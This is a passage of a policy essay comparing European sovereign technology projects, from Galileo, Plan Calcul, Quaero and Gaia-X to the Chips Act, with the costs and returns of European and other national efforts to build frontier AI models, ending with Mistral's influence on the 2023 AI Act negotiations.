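Europe's largest influence on GPS came two years later. Hein's team in Munich and the French space agency used a computer to search for a better open signal. The resulting signal, MBOC, combined ten parts of the agreed signal with one part of another that spread its power over a wider range of frequencies. It cut a typical tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6. A later column in Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* series recounts that American engineers came to Munich in 2005 for an informal meeting without minutes. The meeting was planned for a week, but they agreed to the new signal after one day.

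The joint working group formally adopted the design in 2006. The United States chose a version of it for its modernised GPS signal, and China developed its own variant for its BeiDou satellites, partly to avoid European patents. An international committee set up under the UN now uses methods from these talks to check whether navigation systems interfere with one another. The column is a participant's account and may overstate the importance of the Munich meeting, but the three systems do share the design.

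In this case, building brought influence over rules abroad. Engineers without a satellite programme could have designed the same signal, but they would have had no treaty committing the Americans to work on it with them. A credible plan to build was enough to get that treaty, and the rest of the influence came from engineering skill.

A European frontier model probably would not push the United States to negotiate as Galileo did. GPS and Galileo share a crowded part of the radio spectrum, and each could disrupt the other, so the United States had to negotiate with Europe once Galileo seemed likely to be built. A French AI model would not interfere with an American one. A very capable open-weight model might give the United States a security reason to negotiate, since anyone could misuse it, but the EU could hardly promote safety by threatening to release a dangerous model.

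Galileo was also able to succeed despite being late. GPS changed slowly, and because the two systems' signals were compatible, phone makers could add Galileo to their receivers without giving up GPS. Users didn't have to pay for either. A frontier model released eight years late would have almost no customers.

Europe would also have to spend more to convince the United States that it was serious. In 2002 ministers got Washington to resume negotiations by approving a €1.1 billion development phase for Galileo. The same sum for frontier AI would be a small fraction of Leicht's $500 billion, and American officials would have good reason to doubt that Europe meant to finish.

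## European projects that fell short: computers, search, cloud and chips

Europe has abandoned large technology projects before. In 1975 France gave up trying to build a national computer industry after nearly nine years, and later European projects in search and cloud computing also failed to produce a lasting competitor. The EU's target for chips now looks out of reach. If such failures still brought influence over foreign rules, or skills that proved useful later, a European frontier model might be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed.

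### The computer Washington would not sell

The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was responsible for both civil nuclear research and nuclear weapons. In 1964 it became interested in new large computers from the American companies Control Data and IBM. But that April the American government had adopted a directive, NSAM 294, against selling equipment that would directly help to develop strategic nuclear weapons not committed to NATO. It refused an export licence in May 1965, according to Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), slides from a French seminar on supercomputers.

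The two governments compromised in October 1966. The United States lifted the embargo for the CEA's civil work but kept it for the weapons division. The CEA acquired a Control Data 6600 a year later and an IBM 360-91 in 1968. Because the CEA ran both civil and weapons work, the arrangement presumably relied on French promises about who used the machines.

The embargo is a precedent for the American order of June 2026, because in both cases the US government stopped American companies from serving willing customers in an allied country. The embargo was much narrower, though, and could not switch off a computer already running in France.

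### Plan Calcul and Unidata

De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, France's first information technology programme, in 1966 to create a French alternative to IBM. Two years earlier, the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer company. By the end of 1966, the government had set up an office for computing and a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), to build computers.

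The plan concentrated on mid-range computers for business. Inria describes the plan's proposed large machine, the P4, as very vague. The plan therefore did little to replace the kind of computer the United States had refused to sell, although that refusal had helped justify the plan.

The government had hoped to run the plan as an industrial venture, but Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the state became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. Public orders gave CII sales, though government purchases made as a matter of policy do little to convince a buyer such as a German bank that French computers are good.

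In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a consortium called Unidata. They planned a shared range of compatible computers to spread development costs over a larger market. CII's French shareholders disagreed about the partnership, partly because one of them, CGE, competed with Siemens in other businesses. In 1975 the French government approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the Paris subsidiary of an American computer maker, and Unidata broke up before the end of the year.

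Time described the merger as an American takeover, though French shareholders held a majority of the new company. Bull survived, and so did Inria, a public research institute founded under the plan in 1967.

### What Kissinger wanted for a licence

The CEA's weapons division still wanted an American computer in 1976, ten years after the Plan Calcul began. Control Data had asked for a licence to sell it a more powerful machine, the CDC 7600. Kissinger recommended an exception to the 1964 directive in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal would offend the French and might discourage their growing military cooperation with the United States. A refusal would slow their nuclear programme somewhat but not stop it.

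France's leverage came from its progress in nuclear weapons, which made a refusal less useful to the United States, and from its value as a military partner. His reasons did not include a French computer that could do the job. If Washington refused, he expected the French to look for a way to combine several less advanced American computers they already had.

Kissinger also hoped the licence would help win French support for tighter voluntary international guidelines on exporting nuclear technology, including plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. He wanted to tell President Giscard d'Estaing about the licence during or after a state visit, once they had held satisfactory talks.

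This is an unusually direct example of a government trying to trade access to its companies' technology for another government's support for a norm. In December 1976, France announced that it would stop authorising new exports of such plants. But the US government had also been pressing for this in other ways, so the computer may have made little difference.

### Quaero and Theseus

France and Germany agreed in April 2005 to develop technology policy together, and a high-level group then proposed Quaero, a project to develop new search tools. According to Science|Business' *Germany gets EU go ahead for Internet project*, the two countries then ran separate national programmes, which they hoped would collaborate. France kept the name Quaero, and Germany called its programme Theseus. Quaero worked on processing multimedia content automatically, while Theseus focused more on "semantic" technologies,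 which try to work out what data means from its context.

Quaero's business plan was much more modest than its political promise. Expatica (2008) called it a European rival to Google. But Thomson, the French technology group leading the project's 23 partners, planned to sell mainly to network operators, content distributors and film studios, according to the European Commission's announcement, which the blog Buziaulane (2008) reprinted.

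Quaero and Theseus also had far less money than Google. Quaero was expected to cost €199 million over its first five years, with France paying €99 million. The total came to about €40 million a year, or $61 million at the exchange rate of the time. Google spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007, roughly 35 times Quaero's annual budget. Theseus had €120 million from the German government, according to CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project*, and DW reported another €90 million from the companies and institutes taking part. An analyst quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Aid Package For Theseus Web 3.0 Project May Need Boost* warned that Germany would need a substantially larger budget to take the lead.

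Approval was also slow. The European Commission (2008) cleared the French aid on 11 March 2008, nearly three years after the original agreement, and Expatica reported that Quaero had not yet started for lack of funding. The Commission argued that the market would not fund the project on its own because the partners had divergent interests and might fail. Both concerns supported the case for a subsidy, and both proved correct.

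The Commission also concluded that the aid would not give Thomson market power and that its competitors would probably keep investing in research. That was a sensible test for a subsidy, but it meant the Commission approved a project it did not expect to disrupt the market much.

Neither programme produced a search engine that competed with Google, though they paid for years of research on subjects such as speech recognition and image analysis. Exalead, a French search company that took part in Quaero, survived as part of Dassault Systèmes, the software company that bought it in 2010. Neither programme seems to have changed how Google or any foreign government treated search.

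### Two French clouds and Gaia-X

France next tried to create a national provider of cloud computing, which lets customers rent computers over the internet. It wanted French organisations to have a provider not subject to American law. The companies it first brought together could not agree, so in 2012 it backed two competing ventures. Orange and Thales owned most of Cloudwatt, and SFR and Bull owned most of Numergy. The state committed €75 million to each venture for a third of its shares.

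Amazon had opened its cloud business six years earlier and was repeatedly cutting its prices. Splitting the money left each French company with less to spend on software and data centres, in a business where size lowers costs. Neither had a guaranteed customer, because the state did not commit its ministries to using them. Both sold far less than planned. Orange and SFR took full control of their ventures within about four years, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020.

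Two of the sponsors later helped set up "trusted cloud" companies in France, Orange with one that runs Microsoft's technology and Thales with one that runs Google's. These companies give French customers more legal protection than an ordinary American service, but they depend on American software.

Gaia-X, which the German government proposed in 2019 and France soon joined, was closer to a standards body than to the Plan Calcul. Its 22 French and German founding members planned a set of common rules, not the European cloud provider that many people expected. These rules would let customers combine services from several providers, move their data between them and check which country's law applied.

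Amazon, Microsoft, Google and several Chinese companies joined Gaia-X, although only European companies could sit on the board. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that the association had lost direction and was reinforcing the status quo. Gaia-X has published specifications and labels, and Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry, builds on its ideas. But no law or large buyer required a Gaia-X label, so the American providers could join without changing the products that most Europeans already used.

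Gaia-X shows the risk of writing standards instead of building. GSM also began with a document, but the operators who wrote it were the ones who would buy the equipment.

### The 20 percent target for chips

The EU's chip policy involves far more money. The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, after pandemic shortages had stopped European car factories, and the law came into force in September 2023. It was meant to help the EU reach its 2030 target of producing 20 percent, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) calls meeting that target very unlikely and cites a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent.

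The target started from the wrong baseline. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres, a label for the newest generations of manufacturing, and set out to double a share that it put at 10 percent in 2020. That 10 percent was EU-headquartered companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry, including companies that make machines and materials. The EU's share of cutting-edge production in 2020 was zero, because only two companies, in Taiwan and South Korea, made even 5-nanometre chips, and no plant in the EU could make anything below 22 nanometres.

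Such chips would also have done little about the shortage that prompted the law. In the short term, European companies expected to need mostly older chips, mainly those of 65 to 90 nanometres. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Commission proposed the law without a comprehensive impact assessment. The Commission said the crisis left no time for one, but the auditors reply that a new strategy was already long overdue.

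An earlier strategy, from 2013, had also missed its aim, which would have required Europe to double the value of its chip production by 2020–2025. Europe's manufacturing capacity grew by 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, but capacity in the rest of the world grew faster. The Commission never fully evaluated why the strategy fell short.

The Chips Act promised at least €43 billion in policy-driven investment and about as much again from private companies, or €86 billion in total. The Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion of this, roughly 5 percent. National governments and companies controlled most of the rest, and the Commission had no mandate to coordinate their spending. In 2022 ASML estimated that reaching a 20 percent share would take €251 billion, nearly three times the total. ASML has an interest in a high estimate, but the largest manufacturers worldwide had budgeted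 €405 billion for 2020 to 2023 alone.

With so few large projects, one company's decision could also disrupt the plan. The auditors counted 13 planned or approved plants of the innovative kind the law was meant to encourage. Only two would have made cutting-edge chips, and the chipmaker behind both had put them on hold. Intel has since scrapped a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*.

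In the same article Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, defends the law's record. He says the world market had doubled in a few years and Europe had kept its share after two decades of decline. That is a fair point, because keeping the same share of a doubled market takes a lot of growth, but it doesn't show how much of that growth would have happened without the law.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Chips Act, credits the Act with five advanced pilot lines and more than €52 billion committed to production plants. But according to the Commission's evaluation, the EU still has less than 10 percent of the world market, and the loss or delay of large projects shows that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved". The evaluation also cites weak demand as a cause, since new plants may stand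 partly idle if nobody has agreed to buy their chips. The new proposal would therefore let public buyers consider security of supply as well as price in some purchases, a small step towards what the telephone operators did for GSM in 1987.

### The cases compared

| Project | Public cost | Committed buyer | Governments steering | Position at the start | Product | Influence on rules abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
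| GSM | No single budget | Yes, 15 operators | Many, with operators from 13 countries | Level, with no finished product on sale | Mobile networks in most of the world | Large |
| Airbus | About $15 billion in loans, at face value | A few early airline orders | Four | Well behind American makers | Lasting competitor to Boeing | Small |
| Galileo | About $14 billion | No, signals are free | All EU members | GPS already in service | Works, eight years late | Treaty with the United States and a shared signal design |
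| Plan Calcul and Unidata | Nearly nine years of state support | Partly, the French state | One, then partners from three countries | Far behind IBM | Mid-range computers, no independent company | None evident |
| Quaero and Theseus | €219 million in approved aid | No | Two, separately | Far behind Google | Research and software tools | None evident |
| Cloudwatt and Numergy | €150 million committed | No | One | Six years behind Amazon | Both lost their independence, and Cloudwatt closed | None evident |
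| Gaia-X | National grants, no single budget | No | Two, then more | Far behind American providers | Specifications and labels | Slight at most |
| Chips Act | About €43 billion planned, partly from industry | No | EU and 27 members | No cutting-edge plants | Pilot lines and new plants, share under 10 percent | None evident |

Spending more did not bring more influence. The Chips Act has by far the largest planned spending but no visible effect on foreign rules, while GSM had no central budget.

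The table gives little support to the common view that European projects fail because too many governments are involved. France alone steered the Plan Calcul and the two French cloud projects, which also fell short. Quarrels between countries or companies did hurt Unidata, Quaero and Galileo in its early years, but GSM survived a similar quarrel without reducing the number of countries involved.

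A committed buyer helped GSM, while the lack of one hurt the French clouds and may leave new chip plants underused. But CII failed even with the French state as a customer, and Galileo succeeded without a committed buyer. The buyer's share of the market probably matters. GSM's operators made up most of their market, while French ministries were a small part of the market for computers.

Airbus and Galileo both succeeded after starting well behind an American leader, so a late start can be overcome in a slow-moving industry. In computers, search, cloud services and chips, which all change more slowly than frontier AI, the leaders kept improving while Europe was still organising its projects.

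Only GSM and Galileo clearly influenced rules abroad, and in both cases foreigners needed compatibility with the European system. Airbus sold thousands of aircraft without creating that need. Gaia-X tried to make compatibility its main benefit, but customers could already get what they wanted from a single American provider. On this evidence, a successful European AI model would bring less influence over norms than its commercial success might suggest.

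Eight cases are too few to establish any of these patterns, particularly when the table has six columns to search for them. The cases were also chosen because they are famous, and a list that included Concorde, the Ariane rockets or dozens of forgotten research programmes might look quite different. The projects are at different stages, too. Galileo would have counted as a failure in 2007, when talks with its private partners stalled, and the Chips Act is only three years old.

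Nobody can observe what would have happened without the projects. Europe's share of the chip market might have fallen further. France might have kept a stronger computer company if it had let Bull and CII compete without a plan, or it might have had none.

### What failed projects left behind

Supporters of such projects can reply that even a failure can bring bargaining power or competence. The best evidence for bargaining power is the timing of the 1966 compromise, which came within months of the launch of the Plan Calcul. Washington may have wanted to give France less reason to build its own large computers, much as it returned to negotiations when Europe approved Galileo. But CII barely existed in October 1966 and had no firm plan for a machine of that size. American companies also wanted the sales. Kissinger's memorandum ten years later did not mention French competition.

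Quaero, Theseus and the two French clouds are even weaker evidence that Europe can win concessions by building rivals to American products. Their budgets were so small, and their products so far behind, that American companies and the US government had little reason to offer Europe anything in return for stopping them.

The evidence for competence is better. In October 2010 Bull began running Tera100 for the CEA's weapons division. It was the first supercomputer designed and built in Europe to pass a petaflop, or a million billion operations a second, according to Scientific Computing World's *French nuclear weapons blast European supercomputing towards exascale*. The United States had refused to supply this division in the 1960s, and it now had a French-built machine, though one with Intel processors. This took 45 years, and the CEA's later orders deserve at least as much credit as the Plan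 Calcul.

Governments can also fund expertise without promising to overtake a market leader. Grants to the same laboratories would have paid for most of Quaero's research. The auditors examined two EU-backed projects that developed equipment for making cutting-edge chips. Both achieved their research aims, but chipmakers now use the equipment mainly outside the EU, and the projects did little for the 20 percent target. Still, Europe's strength in this kind of equipment gives it more bargaining power than any of the failed projects did.

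Europe makes advanced chip-making equipment, but this gives it only limited power over export rules. After the United States restricted exports of such equipment to China in 2022, it pressed the Netherlands to do the same, and the Dutch government agreed to further controls in March 2023.

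## What sovereign AI efforts have cost and returned

Europe makes the machines that print advanced chips, but a European frontier developer would still have to buy the chips. Computing is the largest cost of frontier AI. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and nearly all the rest on staff.

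The price has risen steeply since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In 2023 it spent $433 million, or about four days of spending at the 2026 rate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, Quartz (2026) reported.

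Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to this cost. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter on revenue of $17 billion, and attributes it largely to computing. But those figures imply about $40 billion in costs, four times You's estimate for computing. The loss for the same quarter of 2025, $12.1 billion, was larger than Epoch AI's figure for the whole year's expenses, which excludes changes in the paper value of financial liabilities. Such changes probably explain much of both losses. The company's spending plans are a better guide. It expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030.

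Much lower cost figures also circulate, usually for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor that learns which of the leader's experiments worked can avoid running many experiments itself and copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

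The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $312 million in the first six. At those rates, each would have spent between 4 and 7 percent as much as Anthropic over a full year. Z.ai's open models now rank above Mistral's Large 4, so in 2025, at least, a developer could get within months of the frontier for well under a billion dollars a year.

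### Leicht's budget

Leicht's proposal is for a coalition of governments to reach the frontier itself, and his essay breaks the $500 billion down by item.

| Item, over four years | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
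| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing capacity until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips in May 2026. A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so the project's chips would equal about a third of that total.

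Leicht's $500 billion estimate starts from the computing capacity that one major American developer had already scheduled. He warns that he is no expert on chips and may be "off by a lot". The project would serve few customers at first, so it could use more of its chips for research. But American plans have grown since June, and $500 billion is now close to what Anthropic alone expects to spend by the end of 2030. If anything, the estimate looks low for a project that also has to catch up.

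Jakob Uszkoreit co-invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026) reports that he wants to build a European AI with his own team and thinks it would cost €50 billion, partly to pay for data centres that are available quickly. That is about a tenth of Leicht's figure, and it would cover little more than a year of Anthropic's computing at the current rate. It might be enough to build a very good AI that still trails the frontier.

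Leicht expects the project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model if things go well, even with the full budget. It would also depend on American goodwill throughout, because Nvidia designs the chips and Washington can restrict their export. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies if Washington does so.

### The European Future AI Initiative

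On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a pool of public computing capacity and private investment for a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

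The computing time is less certain than the money. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, gives 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so the number of chips running constantly would be

100,000,000 ÷ (365 × 24) ≈ 11,400,

or 0.4 percent of Leicht's 3 million. The true share is probably smaller, because many chips in Europe's public supercomputers are older than Blackwell. In money, €1 billion is about what Anthropic spends on computing in ten days.

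Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. If older chips rent for about $2 an hour, the public computing time would be worth another $200 million a year. The two would total well over €1.5 billion over five years, so the headline figure seems to leave out some of the computing or value it at a lower rate. Either way, governments would contribute at least as much as companies.

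This is a large laboratory by European standards. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for two months, using about 5.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI's annual computing allowance could cover 17 such runs. But if final training took only a tenth of EFAI's computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, EFAI could complete only one or two a year. It could perhaps match Mistral, but it could not overtake Anthropic by the same methods.

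EFAI plans to use different methods. Le Fil IA reports that the initiative will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, which learn to predict what happens when objects move or someone acts on them. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed physical AI and world models among the early priorities, along with AI agents and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The comparison with Leicht's budget is therefore a little unfair, because finding a new idea can cost little. For example, the Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days.

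Leicht considers such projects long shots. Nobody knows whether a better design exists, and a developer with far more chips and researchers would probably find it first. If EFAI publishes a better design, other companies will be able to use it, as OpenAI used Google's published Transformer to build the first ChatGPT. The companies with the most chips, most of them American, will be able to use it on the largest scale.

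The launch was also late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* discusses what appears to be the same project under an earlier name, when France, Germany and the Commission planned to start it in the first quarter of 2026. If the laboratory opens on its new schedule, it will be about a year behind. Anthropic's computing budget is growing so fast that a fixed sum falls by about three quarters relative to it in a year.

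### European models so far

Mistral is Europe's largest effort. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and it raised about €2.8 billion in its four main funding rounds up to September 2025. ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the last round and became the largest shareholder. According to Epoch AI, Mistral had annualized revenue of less than $1 billion in late 2025, as did every other specialist model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that those two had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion by August 2026. That total is a bit inflated because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, but accounting differences can't explain a hundredfold gap.

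Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was once Germany's main challenger to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, but only about €110 million was equity investment. Most of the rest was advance orders from customers and research funding from a foundation linked to the Schwarz retail group. Within a year the company had stopped competing to build the largest models and was selling software that helps governments and businesses use AI, including other companies' models. It has since merged with Cohere, the Canadian developer. Its German customers kept a non-US supplier, but Germany no longer had an independent developer of large models.

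Public projects have spent much less. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about twenty universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for all the EU's official languages. That budget would pay for roughly nine hours of Anthropic's computing. The project is valuable because it covers languages that large developers neglect and produces training data and tools that other researchers can use. The Latvian company Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours in a 2024 EU competition and used them to train an open model of 30 billion parameters focused on Baltic, Nordic and Slavic languages.

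Switzerland's Apertus is the best of these public projects as a demonstration. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. The wider programme behind it had started with about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU-hours. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than a thousand languages. A standard approximation gives its training computation as six times the product of those numbers:

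6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The computation used to train Apertus, a Swiss model, was about two thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1, a Meta model that was then a year old. Meta published only Llama's weights, while the Swiss team also released its data recipes, code and intermediate versions. The team excluded from its training data pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when it had copies made before the opt-out.

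### South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore

In August 2025 the South Korean government picked five teams, led by companies including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to compete to build AI models that reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) on chips, data and staff for the teams. Officials planned to assess the teams every six months and drop the weakest.

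In January 2026 the contest's judges dropped two teams. One was Naver Cloud, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models, although the rules required teams to build their own. The contest gave several companies experience of training very large models, and its judges dropped well-known companies, which European programmes have often found hard to do. But by October no Korean model had beaten Large 4 in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

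The United Arab Emirates started earlier. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, which briefly led a popular ranking of open models. The largest version took about 7 million GPU-hours to train. In 2025 another Emirati team built a reasoning model, K2 Think, by adapting an Alibaba model. By then the government was putting far more money into data centres, including a campus where OpenAI is a tenant. This investment brought the country American chips under American security conditions. Agreeing to those conditions is closer to accepting another country's norms than to setting norms itself.

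Singapore has a narrower goal. In December 2023 it announced a programme of 70 million Singapore dollars, about $52 million, to develop models that handle Southeast Asian languages and local contexts. The team behind its SEA-LION model trained a small first version from scratch. It builds later versions by further training open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on regional text. This saves the cost of training a base model and lets the team benefit when the foreign developers improve theirs, but it depends on those developers continuing to publish weights.

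| Effort | Known money or computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | About €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | Best model from outside the United States and China, some way behind the leaders |
| Aleph Alpha | Over $500 million announced, about €110 million of it for shares | Stopped building the largest models and merged with Cohere |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | Open data, tools and models for European languages |
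| Apertus | About 20 million francs and 10 million GPU-hours for the wider programme | Fully open model, about a year behind open-weight models of its size |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won planned | Several large national models |
| United Arab Emirates | About 7 million GPU-hours for the largest Falcon | A brief lead among open models in 2023 |
| Singapore | 70 million Singapore dollars | Foreign models adapted to regional languages |

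The amounts are not strictly comparable because some are private investment, some are public grants, and free time on a public supercomputer is often not given a monetary value.

### Committed money and hoped-for money

Europe's newer programmes have much larger headline figures, but governments have committed only a small part of the money. The main example is the EU's gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. In February 2025 the EU launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The Decoder described plans for four centres with about 100,000 advanced chips. By July 2026 seven centres were planned, and the cost had risen to €30 billion.

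Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion of that was committed. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU was offering €10 billion. Both can be right, because the money offered is committed only once a bidder wins it and the budget is in place. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU will pay up to €500 million each for four smaller projects and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones, a total of at most €5 billion. Presumably, member states would supply the other half of the €10 billion and private investors the remaining €20 billion.

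The timetable has also slipped. In December 2025, Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality* reported that the call for projects was expected in January or February. The call opened on 30 July and closed on 12 November, and the EU expects to name the winners in early 2027.

If all seven centres had 100,000 chips each, Europe would have 700,000, just under a quarter of what Leicht wants for one developer, and many companies and researchers would share them. The chips would still be American, though the European Commission expects steady demand to encourage European companies to design their own. Gigafactories could therefore make it easier to run models in Europe without producing a European frontier model.

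The proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would buy shares in companies working on AI, chips and other technologies. The Commission was still setting it up in early December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money, as this fund would. GSM and the Chips Act fit that pattern, but Galileo was years late even though the EU bought it for itself.

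| Programme | Headline | How firm the money was in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion offered, about €1 billion committed in July, no winners yet |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Fund not yet set up, and dependent on private investors |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion | €800 million promised by private partners, plus public computing time |
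| SPRIND's frontier contest | Up to €1 billion for each of three laboratories | Up to €25 million per team, with the €1 billion still to be raised |
| Industrial AI project of 19 EU states | Over €10 billion | Planned for industrial technologies |

SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a contest that will start with up to ten teams and keep no more than three after two years (SPRIND, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*). *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes a project meant to build a European AI ecosystem for industry rather than a frontier model. The European Commission is also running a competition to fund a single project that would train a frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026).

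The headline figures add up to nearly €100 billion, but that total means little because some of the programmes may count the same public computers or private investors, and most of the money would go to data centres and companies that do not train large models. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), which tries to trace how the EU funds AI, devotes separate sections to the problems with the public and private data. Governments will decide much of the actual funding when they negotiate the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists, warns that anything left out of that budget will not exist before 2035. Some signatories have companies or laboratories that would benefit, but they are right that the negotiations matter more than the announcements.

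### What the money bought

None of these efforts has reached the frontier. Lack of money is only part of the reason, since Z.ai got ahead of Mistral on a budget that Mistral could probably have matched. China has more engineers who have trained large models, and it has several strong developers that publish their work, so each can build on what the others do. A European developer can read the same publications but has fewer nearby labs to hire from.

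Followers have done badly as businesses so far. Z.ai spent nearly twelve times its revenue in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the first nine months. Anthropic spent roughly twice its revenue that year. Mistral's investors may still do well, especially if European governments and companies start to prefer a supplier whose service the US government cannot cut off. But those customers would be paying for independence, so a large order from a French ministry would be weak evidence that anyone in Brazil would choose the same model.

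The return on skills looks better. Mistral brought researchers back from American companies, and the Apertus team learned to run a training job on thousands of chips at once. Europe's AI Office needs such people too. They still lack some of the experience needed to judge the latest American models. Leicht insists that his project would have to hire most of its engineers from the leading developers, with the most senior earning $5–8 million a year. A regulator can't pay that, but it could recruit from a Swiss or Finnish university project, which makes modest public models a fairly cheap way to train evaluators.

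National models also offer some protection against being cut off. The US government cannot switch off a copy of Large 4 or Apertus already running on a hospital's own computers. But a Chinese open-weight model would offer the same protection, and the best Chinese models are stronger. A European model is more valuable as a safeguard if users distrust Chinese software or Chinese developers stop publishing weights. Installed chips matter as much as the model. A government could store weights for years, but without enough chips in Europe it could not run them for everyone who suddenly needed them.

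In October 2026, the German government announced a deal with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, the German researchers Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) called the deal sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications.

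Influence on norms is the smallest return so far, and there are few examples. The clearest is Apertus, a competent model whose Swiss developers respected copyright opt-outs and published the details of its data. A developer that tells the AI Office this is impossible now has to explain why the Swiss could do it. The developer can still reply that the same rules would do more harm at the frontier, where every source of data matters, and no leading developer is known to have changed its practice because of Apertus. SPRIND argues that "Frontier AI encodes values and power", so Europe gives both away if it relies on foreign models. That claim is partly about models' outputs, which depend on more than where their developers are.

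### How Mistral changed what France wanted

The best-documented political effect of a European developer was on European governments. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for rules on foundation models, then the term for general-purpose models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, by then advised Mistral and held shares in it. He helped organise an open letter from more than 150 executives, who warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

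That autumn, negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November, French, German and Italian officials opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting. A week later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card, a short document on what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first.

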